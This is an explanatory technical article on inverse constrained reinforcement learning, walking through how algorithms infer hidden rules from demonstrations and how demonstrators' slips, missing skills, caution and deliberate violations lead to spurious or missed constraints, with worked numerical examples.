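# How demonstrators' mistakes and violations mislead the inference of constraints

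## How constraints are inferred from demonstrations

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers unwritten rules from the recorded behaviour of a person or program, called the demonstrator. Given the demonstrator's goal and examples of how they pursue it, an algorithm estimates which states or actions they treat as off limits. Most papers call the demonstrator an "expert", which assumes a competence the demonstrator may not have. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists driving, robot control and medical treatment among the likely uses of ICRL, because skilled people in these fields keep to limits that are hard to write down exactly.

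Suppose a robot shares a room with people who cross it from one door to the other. The robot's map shows no obstacle on the straight line between the doors, yet everyone curves around the same patch of floor. Perhaps the patch is wet, a rule forbids walking on it, or people just prefer the other side of the room. The reason matters because the robot has to plan its own route. Scobee and Sastry (2019) studied a nearly identical case in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle to a fixed goal, divided the floor into one-foot squares, and gave their algorithm the paths but not the obstacle.

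### Decision processes and constraints

The usual model for such a problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (here the squares of the floor), the actions available in each state (such as a step north or east), the probability of each next state after an action, a distribution over starting states, and a numerical reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A trajectory ξ is a sequence of states and actions from start to finish. Its reward R(ξ) is the sum of the rewards at each step, often with a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight. For the walkers, the reward is roughly minus the distance walked. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

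A constrained decision process adds a cost c(s, a), zero or positive, and a budget d. The best policy is now the one that earns the most reward while its expected total cost stays within the budget:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

If d is zero, every step must have zero cost, and the result is a hard constraint, a rule that forbids certain states or actions outright. If d is above zero, the constraint is soft. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with the rule "do not use more than 3 units of energy". A hard constraint applies this limit to every trip, while a soft one applies it only to the average, so a trip that uses five units is acceptable if another uses one. Hard constraints are suited to preventing collisions, and soft ones to settings where outcomes are partly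 random and the probability of breaking a rule can rarely be reduced to zero.

Scobee and Sastry represent hard constraints as a set C of state-action pairs. Imposing C means deleting those actions from the model. If a state loses all its actions, the actions that lead into it are deleted too, and so on until nothing more changes. Their example is a general model of cars that includes speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². For one particular car on one particular road, the law may rule out anything above 100 km/h, and the engine may rule out anything above 4 m/s². Both limits go into C in the same mathematical form, so C doesn't distinguish legal limits from physical ones.

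### Why researchers take the reward as given

Most ICRL methods assume that the reward is known. The reason for this large assumption is that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a rule from a preference. Many pairs of reward and constraint produce identical paths. For example, someone who walks round the patch may be obeying a prohibition, or may dislike the patch enough to take the extra steps.

The difference between a constraint and a penalty shows only when circumstances change. In an example from the survey by Liu and colleagues, the shortest route to a goal passes through a state X and earns a reward of 10, while the next shortest avoids X and earns 9. The demonstrator always takes the second route. This could be because X is forbidden, or because X carries a penalty of 1.5, which lowers the first route's reward to 8.5. Both explanations fit the data perfectly. But if the second route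 earned only 8, an agent that had inferred the penalty would go through X, while an agent that had inferred the constraint would still avoid it. Going through X may do no harm if X is a wet patch, but it will if X is a stairwell.

Fixing the reward in advance removes this ambiguity. In Scobee and Sastry's method, the reward can come from a generic description of the task, such as "minimize time to the goal", or from earlier data. In their walking experiment, they estimated it from data on people crossing the same space without the obstacle. Most methods still fix the reward in advance, but *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sorts demonstrators into groups, each with its own reward weights, and infers the constraints that all the groups share.

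### The maximum-entropy likelihood

Even with the reward fixed, many constraints explain the same paths. The walkers never stepped on the patch, but they never visited the far corner of the room either. Scobee and Sastry needed a way to say that the first absence is informative and the second is not, and they found it in a probability model of the demonstrator that comes from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. In a deterministic world, where each action has one certain outcome, the probability of a trajectory under constraint set C is

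P(ξ | C) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ is feasible, and 0 if it contains a forbidden step.

The rationality parameter β measures how strongly the demonstrator favours high reward. At β = 0 every feasible trajectory is equally likely, and as β grows the demonstrator approaches a perfect optimiser. Dividing by Z(C), the sum of exp(βR) over all trajectories feasible under C, makes the probabilities sum to one.

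For N independent demonstrations, the likelihood is the product of N such terms. If C forbids a step that some demonstration contains, the product is zero, which is why the method needs demonstrations free of violations. Otherwise, because the demonstrations and the reward are fixed, C affects the likelihood only through Z(C), and the likelihood is largest when Z(C) is smallest. Z(C) shrinks most when C removes the trajectories with the largest values of exp(βR), which are the most probable trajectories under the unconstrained model. If the removed trajectories had total probability p under that model, the likelihood increases by a factor of 1/(1 − p)ᴺ.

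A made-up room with three routes shows the size of the effect. The straight line over the patch has reward −4, a short detour −5 and a long detour −9, and β is 1. Without constraints, the model gives the three routes probabilities of about 73%, 27% and 0.5%. Ten people cross the room and all take the short detour. The probability of that is 0.27 to the tenth power, or about two in a million. If the patch is forbidden, the probability of the short detour rises to 98%, and that of all ten people taking it rises to 83%. If only the long detour is forbidden, the probability of all ten taking the short detour stays at about two in a million, because the length of the long detour already explains why people avoid it.

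Maximizing likelihood alone can forbid too much. In the same example, once the patch is forbidden, forbidding the long detour as well raises the probability of the record from 83% to 100%. If any set of constraints is allowed, maximum likelihood forbids every state and action that no demonstration contains. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding constraints greedily. Their algorithm considers simple candidates (a single state, action or feature of the environment) and repeatedly adds the one that removes the most remaining probability without contradicting a demonstration. It stops when another constraint would bring the predicted distribution of paths only slightly closer to the recorded one. After any number of steps, it has removed at least 63% of the probability that the best combination of as many constraints could remove.

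The stopping threshold strongly affects which constraints the algorithm infers. On a simulated nine-by-nine grid with 100 demonstrations, the inferred constraints matched the true ones, except that the algorithm missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom-right corner, so demonstrators would rarely have made that move even if it were allowed. This ban is a missed constraint, meaning a real rule that the inference fails to find. With fewer demonstrations or a looser threshold, the algorithm chose more spurious constraints, which are rules that do not exist.

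The algorithm made both errors with the human walkers. It found an obstacle in the middle of the floor but left some of the obstacle's squares unmarked, because the marked ones already made a visit to the others improbable. It also marked three squares where there was nothing to avoid. With a looser threshold, it could have marked the rest of the obstacle, but it might also have marked more squares wrongly.

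### The loop used with neural networks

Checking candidates one by one works on a grid but not for a walking robot, whose joint angles and speeds vary continuously. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) replaced the set C with a neural network, the feasibility function φ, which scores each action in each state between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). A trajectory's score is the product of the scores of its steps, so one step near 0 brings the whole score near 0. This product replaces the yes-or-no test of feasibility in the likelihood.

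Training alternates between two stages. First φ stays fixed, and ordinary constrained reinforcement learning trains a policy to earn as much of the known reward as it can, with 1 − φ as the cost and a budget just above zero. (A budget of exactly zero would rule out every policy, because the network never outputs a full 1.) The new policy then generates a batch of counterfactual trajectories, paths that the demonstrator could have taken but did not. In the second stage the policy stays fixed and φ changes, following the gradient of the log-likelihood:

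average of ∇ log φ(ξ) over the demonstrations − average of ∇ log φ(ξ) over the policy's trajectories

The first term raises the score of whatever the demonstrators did, and the second lowers the score of whatever the policy did. The policy then trains again under the revised φ, and the loop repeats until the two sets of trajectories look alike and the terms cancel.

Anwar and colleagues illustrate this with two bridges. The reward favours the shorter, lower bridge, but in the real world a lion sits on it, so the demonstrators cross by the upper one. The simulator contains no lion, so in the first round the policy takes the lower bridge. No demonstration goes there, so φ falls along it, and in later rounds the policy switches to the upper bridge, which is now the best route. The algorithm learns only that the demonstrators did not use a well-rewarded path, not that there was a lion on it.

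Training a policy is slow, so Anwar and colleagues update φ several times per policy. They reweight the old trajectories to account for the changes in φ, and stop when the reweighting becomes unreliable. They also add a penalty that pushes φ towards 1 so that the network forbids as little as possible, which was the purpose of the stopping threshold on the grid. Where the policy and the demonstrators visit the same states, the two terms push φ in opposite directions, which slows training and can give safe states a low score.

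Gaurav and colleagues use a similar loop for soft constraints. They keep a growing collection of past policies and adjust the cost function to make the cost of those policies as high as possible while keeping the demonstrator's expected cost within the budget. They prove that an idealised version converges to the demonstrator's own behaviour, provided that only one policy earns the demonstrator's reward. Their intuition for the proof is that every other policy eventually becomes infeasible. Converging to the demonstrator's behaviour is desirable if the demonstrator is very good.

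### Two assumptions

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) calls it reasonable to infer that places no expert visited must be unsafe. Whether this is reasonable depends on two separate assumptions, which papers often combine in a phrase such as "expert demonstrations".

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, distinguish mistakes from violations. They define a demonstration as satisfying every constraint, at a cost of at most 1 + δ times the lowest that the constraints allow, where δ is the suboptimality bound. (Cost here means distance, time or effort, the reverse of reward, and not the constraint cost c.) With δ = 0.1, a walker whose best permitted route is 10 metres long may take a route of up to 11 metres.

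Their basic algorithm treats the demonstrations as optimal. It divides the space into cells and labels each one safe or unsafe, subject to two conditions. First, every cell on a demonstrated path must be safe, which relies entirely on the demonstrations being free of violations. Second, if the computer can find a path between the same start and goal that scores better on the task's objective than the demonstration, at least one cell on that path must be unsafe. This relies on the demonstrations being optimal, or near enough.

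Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, give a version of the argument behind the second condition as a lemma. Suppose a demonstrator follows the best permitted path, and some alternative from the same point yields more reward, counting what can still be gained from where it ends. If the alternative broke no rule, the demonstrated path would not be the best permitted one, so the alternative must break a rule somewhere. The lemma does not show at which step this happens, and it does not cover alternatives that yield less reward. Zhang and colleagues do not expect its conditions to hold exactly in practice, so they treat a higher-reward alternative as soft evidence of a constraint. Like most of the field, though, they still start from demonstrators who obey the rules and perform close to optimally.

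Assuming that demonstrators act near-optimally protects against inferring spurious constraints. Without this assumption, they may have missed a better path because they couldn't find or follow it, rather than because it was forbidden. Assuming that they never violate constraints protects against missing real ones, because otherwise a demonstrated step may not be allowed. Since these errors are opposite, a method can be robust to the failure of only one assumption.

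### Four kinds of imperfect demonstration

A suboptimal demonstration earns less reward than the constraints would allow. A violating demonstration contains at least one step that the true constraint forbids. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey when discussing learning from fixed datasets, and report that the proportions of good, violating and merely suboptimal trajectories significantly affect the result. But these labels don't identify the cause of a trajectory, which determines whether more data will help.

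The mildest case is a random slip. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, HSE, describes slips as unintended actions that did not go as planned. For example, a walker may drift half a step to the left on one crossing and half a step to the right on the next. A finite β allows for these scattered errors because it gives every permitted path some probability, and more recordings average them out. A slip can still carry someone over a boundary, which makes the demonstration an unintentional violation.

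A demonstrator who lacks a skill makes consistent errors, not random ones. A driver who cannot reverse into a tight space avoids tight spaces every day, so a longer record only strengthens the pattern. Equipment can have the same effect. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) distinguishes noisy, inconsistent demonstrators from competent ones limited by their interface, such as a joystick that controls only some of a robot's movements at a time. These people do as well as the joystick allows, but they may be unable to demonstrate the robot's best behaviour.

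Excess caution looks much the same in the demonstrations but has a different source. The demonstrator can take the better path and no rule forbids it, but they avoid it anyway, as risk-averse drivers do. Their behavior could reflect a different reward, with more weight on danger, but a method that takes the reward as given must attribute the caution to a constraint.

HSE defines a deliberate violation as an intentional departure from a rule or procedure. Such a violation doesn't have to look like poor performance. A speeding driver arrives sooner, so the trajectory may have a higher reward than the best lawful one, and an algorithm that screens demonstrations by reward would keep it.

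Traffic psychologists have long used a similar division. *Over-speeding trend across self-reported driving aberrant behaviors*, a simulator study, follows earlier work that ties mistakes to driving skill and violations to driving style. According to *Network models of driver behavior*, the study that introduced the division proposed separate psychological mechanisms only as a hypothesis, but later papers cited them as proved. The division is also hard to apply in constraint inference, because a trajectory records positions and speeds but not intentions. A car doing 110 km/h in a 100 km/h zone produces the same data whether its driver missed the sign or ignored it.

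## Theory: why avoidance through lack of skill looks like a rule

A recording of someone taking a longer route than necessary does not show why they took it. Constraint inference assumes that the demonstrator would have taken the better route unless a rule forbade it. This is often true of skilled demonstrators, but when a driver avoids a tight space because they cannot reverse into it, the assumption produces a spurious constraint.

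### The cheaper-path argument

Chou and colleagues use the simplest version of this inference. They reason that a path must break a rule if it has the same start and goal as an optimal demonstration, the robot or vehicle can physically follow it, and it scores better on the demonstrator's objective. Researchers can therefore derive examples of unsafe behaviour from safe recordings, without anyone having to behave unsafely.

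On a small grid, a computer can list every path more efficient than the demonstrated one. A car has infinitely many such paths, so Chou and colleagues sample them with a method called hit-and-run, which treats a whole trajectory as a single point in a space with one dimension for every position and control input. Starting from one of the more efficient trajectories, the algorithm picks a random direction in this space, moves a random distance without leaving the set of such trajectories, records the result and repeats. Over many repetitions, the sample covers the set evenly.

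If a trajectory has a lower cost than the demonstration, at least one of its points is unsafe, but it may have dozens of points. The algorithm therefore also keeps most of a demonstration fixed and varies a short stretch of it. If moving a single point lowers the cost, the new point must be unsafe, because every other point lies on the demonstration, which is assumed to be safe.

The last step labels the cells with an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers, here 0 for a safe cell and 1 for an unsafe one. Every cell on a demonstration must be safe, and at least one cell on each lower-cost trajectory must be unsafe. Many maps usually meet these conditions, so the method tests an undecided cell by setting it to safe and checking whether any map still meets them. If none does, the cell counts as "guaranteed unsafe".

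Chou and colleagues illustrate this on a grid of 5×5 cells, where the demonstrators take the shortest path that avoids a U-shaped region. With 25 cells and two possible labels for each, there are about 33.6 million candidate maps to begin with. The number falls as demonstrations come in:

| Demonstrations | Maps left, using only the demonstrated cells | Maps left, using cheaper paths as well |
|---|---|---|
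| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

After four demonstrations, 17 cells are known to be safe and eight are unknown, which leaves 2⁸ = 256 possible maps. The more efficient paths that the demonstrator did not take reduce these to three. All three mark six of the unknown cells as unsafe and differ only over the other two, at least one of which must be unsafe. More demonstrations would not settle which map is correct, because no task on this grid has a more efficient path that crosses one of those two cells without the other.

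In this program, only a demonstration can show that a cell is allowed. A trajectory that does better on the objective than the demonstration can only make the cells along it more suspect. When the objective is to minimize distance, such trajectories exist only where the demonstrator took a detour, because nothing is shorter than a straight line. A demonstrator who makes needless detours therefore creates many shorter alternatives, and the algorithm may infer that cells along them are forbidden.

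Suppose someone walks around a free cell, and every other cell on the direct path is already known to be safe. The program then marks the free cell as guaranteed unsafe. If a later demonstrator crosses it, the conditions contradict each other, and Chou and colleagues resolve the conflict by deleting the direct path that caused it. A single, more capable demonstrator can therefore undo the mistake, but another recording of the same person won't help because they will walk around the cell again.

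Researchers still use the argument in much the same form. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), which describes a system for controlling robots through language, simulates random control inputs, keeps the trajectories with a lower cost than a demonstration, and treats them all as violations. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) goes further and also counts a policy as a violation if it earns the same reward as the expert's but follows a different path. This assumes more than that the expert is optimal, since an optimal expert with two equally good routes might always take the same one out of habit.

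### Where the proof needs a perfect expert

The lemma of Zhang and colleagues has a short proof, which shows exactly where the demonstrator's skill comes in. Take H steps that begin at some state on the expert's path, and score any sequence of actions over those steps by

J = Σ γʰ R(sₕ, aₕ) + γᴴ V*(s_H), with h running from 0 to H − 1

The sum is the reward collected during the stretch. V*(s_H) is the most reward anyone could still collect from the final state without breaking the rule, or minus infinity if every continuation breaks it. Without V*(s_H), a move that gains a little now but leads into a dead end would look like an improvement. By Lemma 1, any alternative with a higher J than a globally optimal expert's own actions breaks the rule at some step.

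The proof assumes that the alternative breaks no rule and derives a contradiction. If the alternative has no permitted continuation, its score is minus infinity, so it cannot score higher. Otherwise, the alternative and its best permitted continuation form a complete permitted path from the same state. A globally optimal expert earns at least as much as any such path would, so the alternative cannot score higher in this case either.

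This argument uses the expert's optimality twice, first to equate the score of the expert's actions with the reward the expert went on to earn, and then to rule out any permitted path that earns more. If the expert is suboptimal, a better permitted path exists, and the alternative may be part of it. The lemma then implies only that either the alternative breaks a rule or the expert could have done better, and the expert's path alone is not enough to tell which.

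A weaker lemma holds if the expert's shortfall has a known bound, though that bound is hard to find. If the expert earns within ε of the best permitted reward from every state on the path, then any alternative that scores more than ε above the expert must still break a rule.

Zhang and colleagues' method does not quite meet the conditions of their lemma. They describe their demonstrators as locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve the path, but the lemma requires that no permitted change of any size would. They also cannot compute V*, so they estimate it from the rewards that the demonstrator went on to collect, and this estimate is too low if the demonstrator is poor. With expert demonstrators the approximation seems good enough, since in each of five simulated tasks at least 92% of the alternatives that the method selected broke the rule.

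### Five trips by the longer route

Probabilistic methods replace the yes-or-no argument with odds, but an unskilled demonstrator misleads them too. Imagine two routes to the same goal. The short one costs 10 and the long one costs 12, and five demonstrations all take the long one. In the maximum-entropy model of Scobee and Sastry, with reward equal to minus the cost, a demonstrator who is free to use either route takes the long one with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), where 2 is the difference in cost. If a rule closes the short route, that probability is 1. The five trips therefore favour the rule by a likelihood ratio of

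(1 + e^(2β))⁵

With β = 1 the ratio is about 41,500, and with β = 0.1 it is about 54. The probability of the rule also depends on how plausible it was beforehand. If one route in a thousand is closed, the prior odds are 1 to 999. Multiplying by the ratio for β = 1 gives odds of about 42 to 1 in favour of the rule, or a probability of 98%. With β = 0.1 the odds are about 18 to 1 against the rule, and its probability is 5%. The same five trips therefore support opposite conclusions about the route, depending on β, which describes the demonstrator.

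Lowering β to allow for a poor demonstrator only delays the error here. At β = 0.1, each further trip by the long route still multiplies the odds by 2.2. After nine trips the rule is more likely than not, and after 20 the odds in its favour exceed 8,000 to 1. Even at β = 0, each trip doubles the odds. This happens because a low β describes an erratic demonstrator. At β = 0.1, the model predicts that someone who is free to choose will take the short route on 55% of trips. No β of zero or more describes a person who is free to take the better route but takes the worse one every time.

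Now suppose that the demonstrator cannot manage the short route at all, perhaps because it includes a ladder. They take the long route with probability 1 whether or not the rule exists. The correct likelihood ratio is therefore 1 for any number of trips, and the odds should stay at 1 to 999. An algorithm with β = 1 that does not model the inability still multiplies the odds by 8.4 per trip. After ten trips, it puts them at more than a million to one in favour of the rule.

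The algorithm could instead treat inability as a possibility, with some probability q. The likelihood ratio can then never exceed 1/q, however many trips this demonstrator makes. If q is 1%, the ceiling is 100, and the odds can rise from 1 in 999 to about 1 in 10 but no further. Progress beyond that point requires a different kind of data, such as a trip by someone who can climb ladders. New tasks can also help if they bring the demonstrator to the same place in a way they can manage, since a driver who cannot reverse into a space may drive into it forwards. (*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) selects new starts and goals automatically.)

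The same mistake occurs when algorithms learn rewards. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines what happens when a learner is wrong about which options a person had. In its example, a robot watches a shopper choose a packet of peanuts and wrongly assumes that they could see both an expensive, flashy packet and a cheap, dull one with more peanuts. Some of these errors do little damage, but in the most extreme case, the robot takes the person's choice to be the worst one possible under the true reward and learns roughly the opposite of what they want. Missing skills and restrictive controls like those described in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* remove options just as dull packaging does.

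### Putting a limit on the shortfall

Chou and colleagues account for imperfect demonstrators with a suboptimality bound δ. If a demonstration costs c, the bound implies that the best permitted path costs at least c/(1 + δ). Any path that costs less than that must break the rule. A path that costs between c/(1 + δ) and c might be a permitted one that the demonstrator missed, so the algorithm no longer counts it as unsafe.

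For the long route, c is 12. With δ = 0.1 the cut-off is 10.9, so the short route, at 10, still counts as unsafe. With δ = 0.3 the cut-off falls to 9.2, and the short route no longer counts as unsafe. The change comes at δ = 0.2, which allows for the demonstrator doing 20% worse than necessary.

Unlike a low β, this repair works for a demonstrator who makes the same detour every time, because the cut-off is the same after five thousand trips at a cost of 12 as after one. But it also makes real rules harder to find. If a rule did close the short route, a perfect demonstrator's trip would also have a cost of 12, and with δ = 0.3 the algorithm would learn nothing from that demonstration. In general, it cannot detect a rule that raises the cost of the best route by a factor smaller than 1 + δ.

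Choosing δ is hard because the lowest permitted cost depends on the constraint the algorithm has to infer. The extra cost from lack of skill also has no natural limit. A learner driver who keeps driving until they find an easy parking space may double the length of the trip, which would require a δ of 1.

Long recordings add another problem, because δ applies to the total cost. In the 12-unit trip, saving 2 units was enough to classify the direct path as unsafe. If the same detour is part of a journey that costs 120, the direct path costs 118. With δ = 0.1, only paths that cost less than 109 count as unsafe, so the direct path no longer does. One could divide the journey into short stretches and allow 10% on each, but that assumes the demonstrator is nearly optimal on every stretch, and a driver may drive perfectly for ten kilometres but park very badly.

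A single δ for everyone also makes little sense when some demonstrators are much better than others. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, which is about learning rewards rather than constraints, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) give each demonstrator a separate, declared level of suboptimality. Each level rules out some of the rewards that could explain the data, and the algorithm keeps those compatible with every demonstrator. The researchers prove that this set can only shrink as data arrive, and that a group without a near-optimal member can be sufficient if its members cover enough of the possible situations. All of this depends on the declared levels being right, since understating a demonstrator's suboptimality can rule out the true reward.

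Chou and colleagues also offer a probabilistic variant that uses the trajectories between c/(1 + δ) and c instead of discarding them. The researcher specifies the probability p that a trajectory in that range is unsafe. Each cell then receives a probability instead of a yes-or-no label. The probabilities along a demonstration must still add up to 0, and those along a suspect trajectory must add up to at least p. Chou and colleagues tested this on people in a driving simulator, with p falling linearly from 1 at 0.9c to 0 at c. A similar line with δ = 0.3 would give the short route a 72% probability of being unsafe.

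With the hard cut-off and a correct δ, the program can prove that particular cells are unsafe, but this variant uses probabilities and loses that guarantee. The researcher must also decide how to spread the 72% over the cells of the short route, for example by preferring smooth maps. The 72% comes from an assumption about how demonstrators fall short. That assumption does not fit a demonstrator who cannot climb the ladder, so in that case 72% has no more basis than 100%.

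### Demonstrators who miss the better option

Some demonstrators are good at following a path but poor at choosing one. A walker may pass a pillar on the right, keeping as close to it as possible, without noticing that the left side is shorter. The path is locally optimal because no small permitted change would shorten it. But if we assume that any shorter path the walker didn't take must be forbidden, we would infer a rule against passing on the left.

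Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, avoid this by giving up the comparison with distant alternatives. They rely only on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard set of equations for the solutions of constrained problems. Leaving out the terms for the robot's known physics, the central ones are

∇cost + λ∇g = 0, with λ ≥ 0 and λg = 0

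Here g is zero or negative where the path is allowed and positive where it is not. The first equation balances the benefit of a small change in the path against the resistance of the constraint, whose strength is λ. The condition λg = 0 means that the constraint resists only where the path touches its boundary. So if a path bends at a point where straightening it would save distance, it must be touching a boundary there. The pillar explains the bend in the walker's path, and we can infer nothing about the left side from that bend.

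The method then looks for every constraint of a given shape, such as a box, that satisfies these conditions for all the demonstrations. A state counts as unsafe only if all those constraints forbid it. If the demonstrations are locally optimal and the assumed shape is right, every state the method marks as unsafe is unsafe.

Chou and colleagues prove in the 2020 paper that, given unlimited data, any unsafe state that can be inferred by assuming local optimality can also be inferred by assuming global optimality. In one of their examples, two demonstrations bend around a box. If the method assumes they are globally optimal, it can infer from the shorter paths not taken that a whole area is unsafe. If it assumes they are only locally optimal, an obstacle as thin as a line would explain both bends, so it cannot mark any area as unsafe. In a second layout, both assumptions recover the full box.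 In a third, the demonstrator is only locally optimal, and a method that assumes global optimality may mark safe states as unsafe.

Assuming local optimality allows for a demonstrator who chooses a poor route, but not for one who follows it poorly or timidly. A walker who keeps a metre away from the pillar could shorten the path by moving slightly inwards, so the path is not locally optimal. The exact KKT conditions then require a boundary where the walker turned, a metre too far out. For such cases, Chou and colleagues have a relaxed version that finds the constraint that comes closest to satisfying the conditions. They found it cautious in practice but could not guarantee this, because there is no general relation between how suboptimal a path is and how badly it violates the KKT conditions.

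The same work allows the demonstrator's preferences to be partly unknown, which bears on excess caution. In one test, the cost function had only two unknown parameters, but these could be negative, so the demonstrator might have wanted a long path. The method learned nothing, because that preference would explain a detour without any obstacle. In another test, the cost function had 20 unknown parameters, all of which penalized distance, and the method recovered the box completely. The result depends on whether any allowed preference would make the detour attractive, as a wish to stay well clear of danger would.

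A demonstrator who sees only part of the scene may not be locally optimal either. Someone looking for an exit walks down a corridor, finds it blocked and turns back. Going straight to the other corridor would have been shorter and was allowed all along, but they had no way of knowing the first was blocked. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) model this in two dimensions in *Inferring Obstacles and Path Validity from Visibility-Constrained Demonstrations*. Their demonstrator can see in every direction but not through obstacles, plans the shortest path around the obstacles it has seen so far, and replans when it sees more.

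Their algorithm searches for layouts of obstacles under which each turn was the best choice at the time. It labels a new path "possibly safe" if it finds such a layout that leaves the path clear, and "certainly unsafe" if it can show that none exists. In a simulated house, the team tested 100 candidate paths in each of 50 runs. On average, 64 were certainly unsafe, 22 remained undecided and 14 were possibly safe. About five of the 14 possibly safe paths were clear in the actual house.

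With this approach, the researcher excuses a detour only when the demonstrator's ignorance explains it, and so needs to know exactly what the demonstrator did not know. This means knowing the points where the demonstrator took in new information and assuming that they remembered everything they saw. The obstacles must consist of straight segments, and a complete search also requires each of them to touch the path at a turn. The search can also be slow. The team ran it for ten hours to reconstruct the surroundings of a scouting robot.

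### States from which failure is unavoidable

Even a demonstrator who is optimal, sees everything and breaks no rule can produce misleading demonstrations. A good driver never hits a tree, and is also never two metres from one at full speed, although no rule forbids that state itself. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that constraint inference cannot distinguish the state that is forbidden from the one that is only avoided.

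In control theory, the failure set contains the states in which failure has already happened, such as a car touching a tree. The backward reachable tube contains these states and all those from which the driver cannot avoid failure if disturbances such as wind act in the worst possible way.

Suppose a rule forbade the whole tube and not just the failure set. Anyone who enters the tube ends up in the failure set, so a driver who never fails already obeys this rule. A driver who avoids the tube also avoids failure, since the tube contains the failure set. The two rules therefore have the same best policies, and no demonstration by an optimal driver can distinguish them.

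A second result concerns what the learning loop finds. In the first round there is no constraint, and the learner's policy is random enough to reach every state at least occasionally. A classifier then compares the states that the policy visits with those that the expert visits. Its ideal output is

ĉ(s) = log[ρ_policy(s) / ρ_expert(s)]

where ρ is the frequency of visits to state s. This is infinite where the expert never goes and finite everywhere else. The expert never enters the tube. If the expert does visit every state outside it, the output is infinite on exactly the tube, and the learned constraint is the tube.

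Lack of skill can break that last condition. If the expert never visits some safe state, ρ_expert is zero there and the formula gives infinity, the same value as for the tree trunk. Qadri and colleagues obtain full coverage by assuming some randomness in the expert's behaviour. They admit this is hard to guarantee in practice and suggest that demonstrations of many tasks can fill the gaps. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) builds on their result to train a function that keeps a robot out of danger. It notes that the learned constraint will include any states that its model of a safe driver would visit but the human expert does not.

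Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on two versions of a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle. One was agile, and the other was sluggish, with less than half the range of control over its speed and steering. For each version, they trained programs that knew where the obstacle was, recorded them on about 200 combinations of start and goal, and ran the inference on the recordings. The learned constraints resembled the tubes that a standard solver calculated. The sluggish car's constraint was larger, although the obstacle was the same. For the agile car, the tube was hardly bigger than the obstacle. Earlier studies had mostly used agile systems, which may be why the inference seemed to find the obstacle itself.

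A constraint learned from one machine may therefore not suit another. If an agile car is given the sluggish car's constraint, it will avoid places where it could easily stop or turn in time. Giving the agile car's constraint to the sluggish car does little harm, because that constraint covers little more than the obstacle itself, and the sluggish car's planner can calculate how early to brake. A driver with slow reactions is much like a car with weak brakes. Failure becomes unavoidable further from the tree for both, and the algorithm learns that distance as if it applied to everyone.

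The integer program of Chou and colleagues finds too little of the real obstacle, whereas the classifier adds space around it. The program marks a cell as guaranteed unsafe only if the cell is unsafe in every map that fits the demonstrations. Chou and colleagues prove that, if the demonstrations are optimal and the obstacle is thick enough, these cells lie inside the obstacle, no deeper than the system can travel in one time step.

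To recover the failure set, Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations from machines with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that all of the constraints forbid. They have not tested this. The same procedure could remove spurious constraints that come from lack of skill, because a place that one driver avoids would no longer count as forbidden once a better driver went there. But it would also remove a real rule if even one demonstrator broke it.

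## Theory: how violations erase or loosen a real constraint

Most methods of constraint inference rule out a constraint if even one demonstration violates it. If someone walks across a patch of floor that everyone else avoids, the method treats the patch as permitted. This makes sense if every demonstrator obeys the rules, but people sometimes break them, by accident or on purpose, and a forbidden step looks the same in the data as a permitted one.

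### One violation among a hundred trips

Scobee and Sastry's maximum-entropy likelihood is a product of one factor per demonstration. If a demonstration breaks a constraint, its factor under that constraint is zero, so a single violation makes the whole likelihood zero.

Take the two routes from the previous section, which cost 10 and 12, with β = 1. This time a real rule closes the short route. Of 100 trips, 99 obey the rule. Without a rule, the model gives each trip a 12% probability of following the long route and an 88% probability of following the short one, so the probability of the whole record is about 3 × 10⁻⁹². Under the true rule it is exactly zero, so maximum likelihood favours the explanation without a rule.

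A million more obedient trips would not change this, because the product would still include a zero. A strong prior belief that the rule exists would not help either, since any prior probability times zero is zero. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* that a set of constraints that excludes even one demonstration is therefore less likely than no constraints at all.

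Scobee and Sastry acknowledged this weakness, writing that every demonstration "must perfectly respect a constraint in order for it to be learned". Otherwise, the method may infer a less restrictive set of constraints. They called for a method that could find constraints that people generally respect, without anyone first picking out the compliant demonstrations. They thought this might help most where nobody has labelled the demonstrations as successes or failures.

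How often the problem arises depends on the size of the record. If a share v of demonstrations break a rule, independently of one another, the probability that n demonstrations include at least one violation is

1 − (1 − v)ⁿ

If each demonstration independently has a v = 2% chance of violating the constraint, the probability of at least one violation in 100 demonstrations is 87%. At that rate, a violation is more likely than not after 35 demonstrations. With 1,000 demonstrations, even a violation rate of 0.1% gives a probability of 63%. Collecting more data therefore makes the method more likely to miss real constraints, even though it reduces the number of spurious ones.

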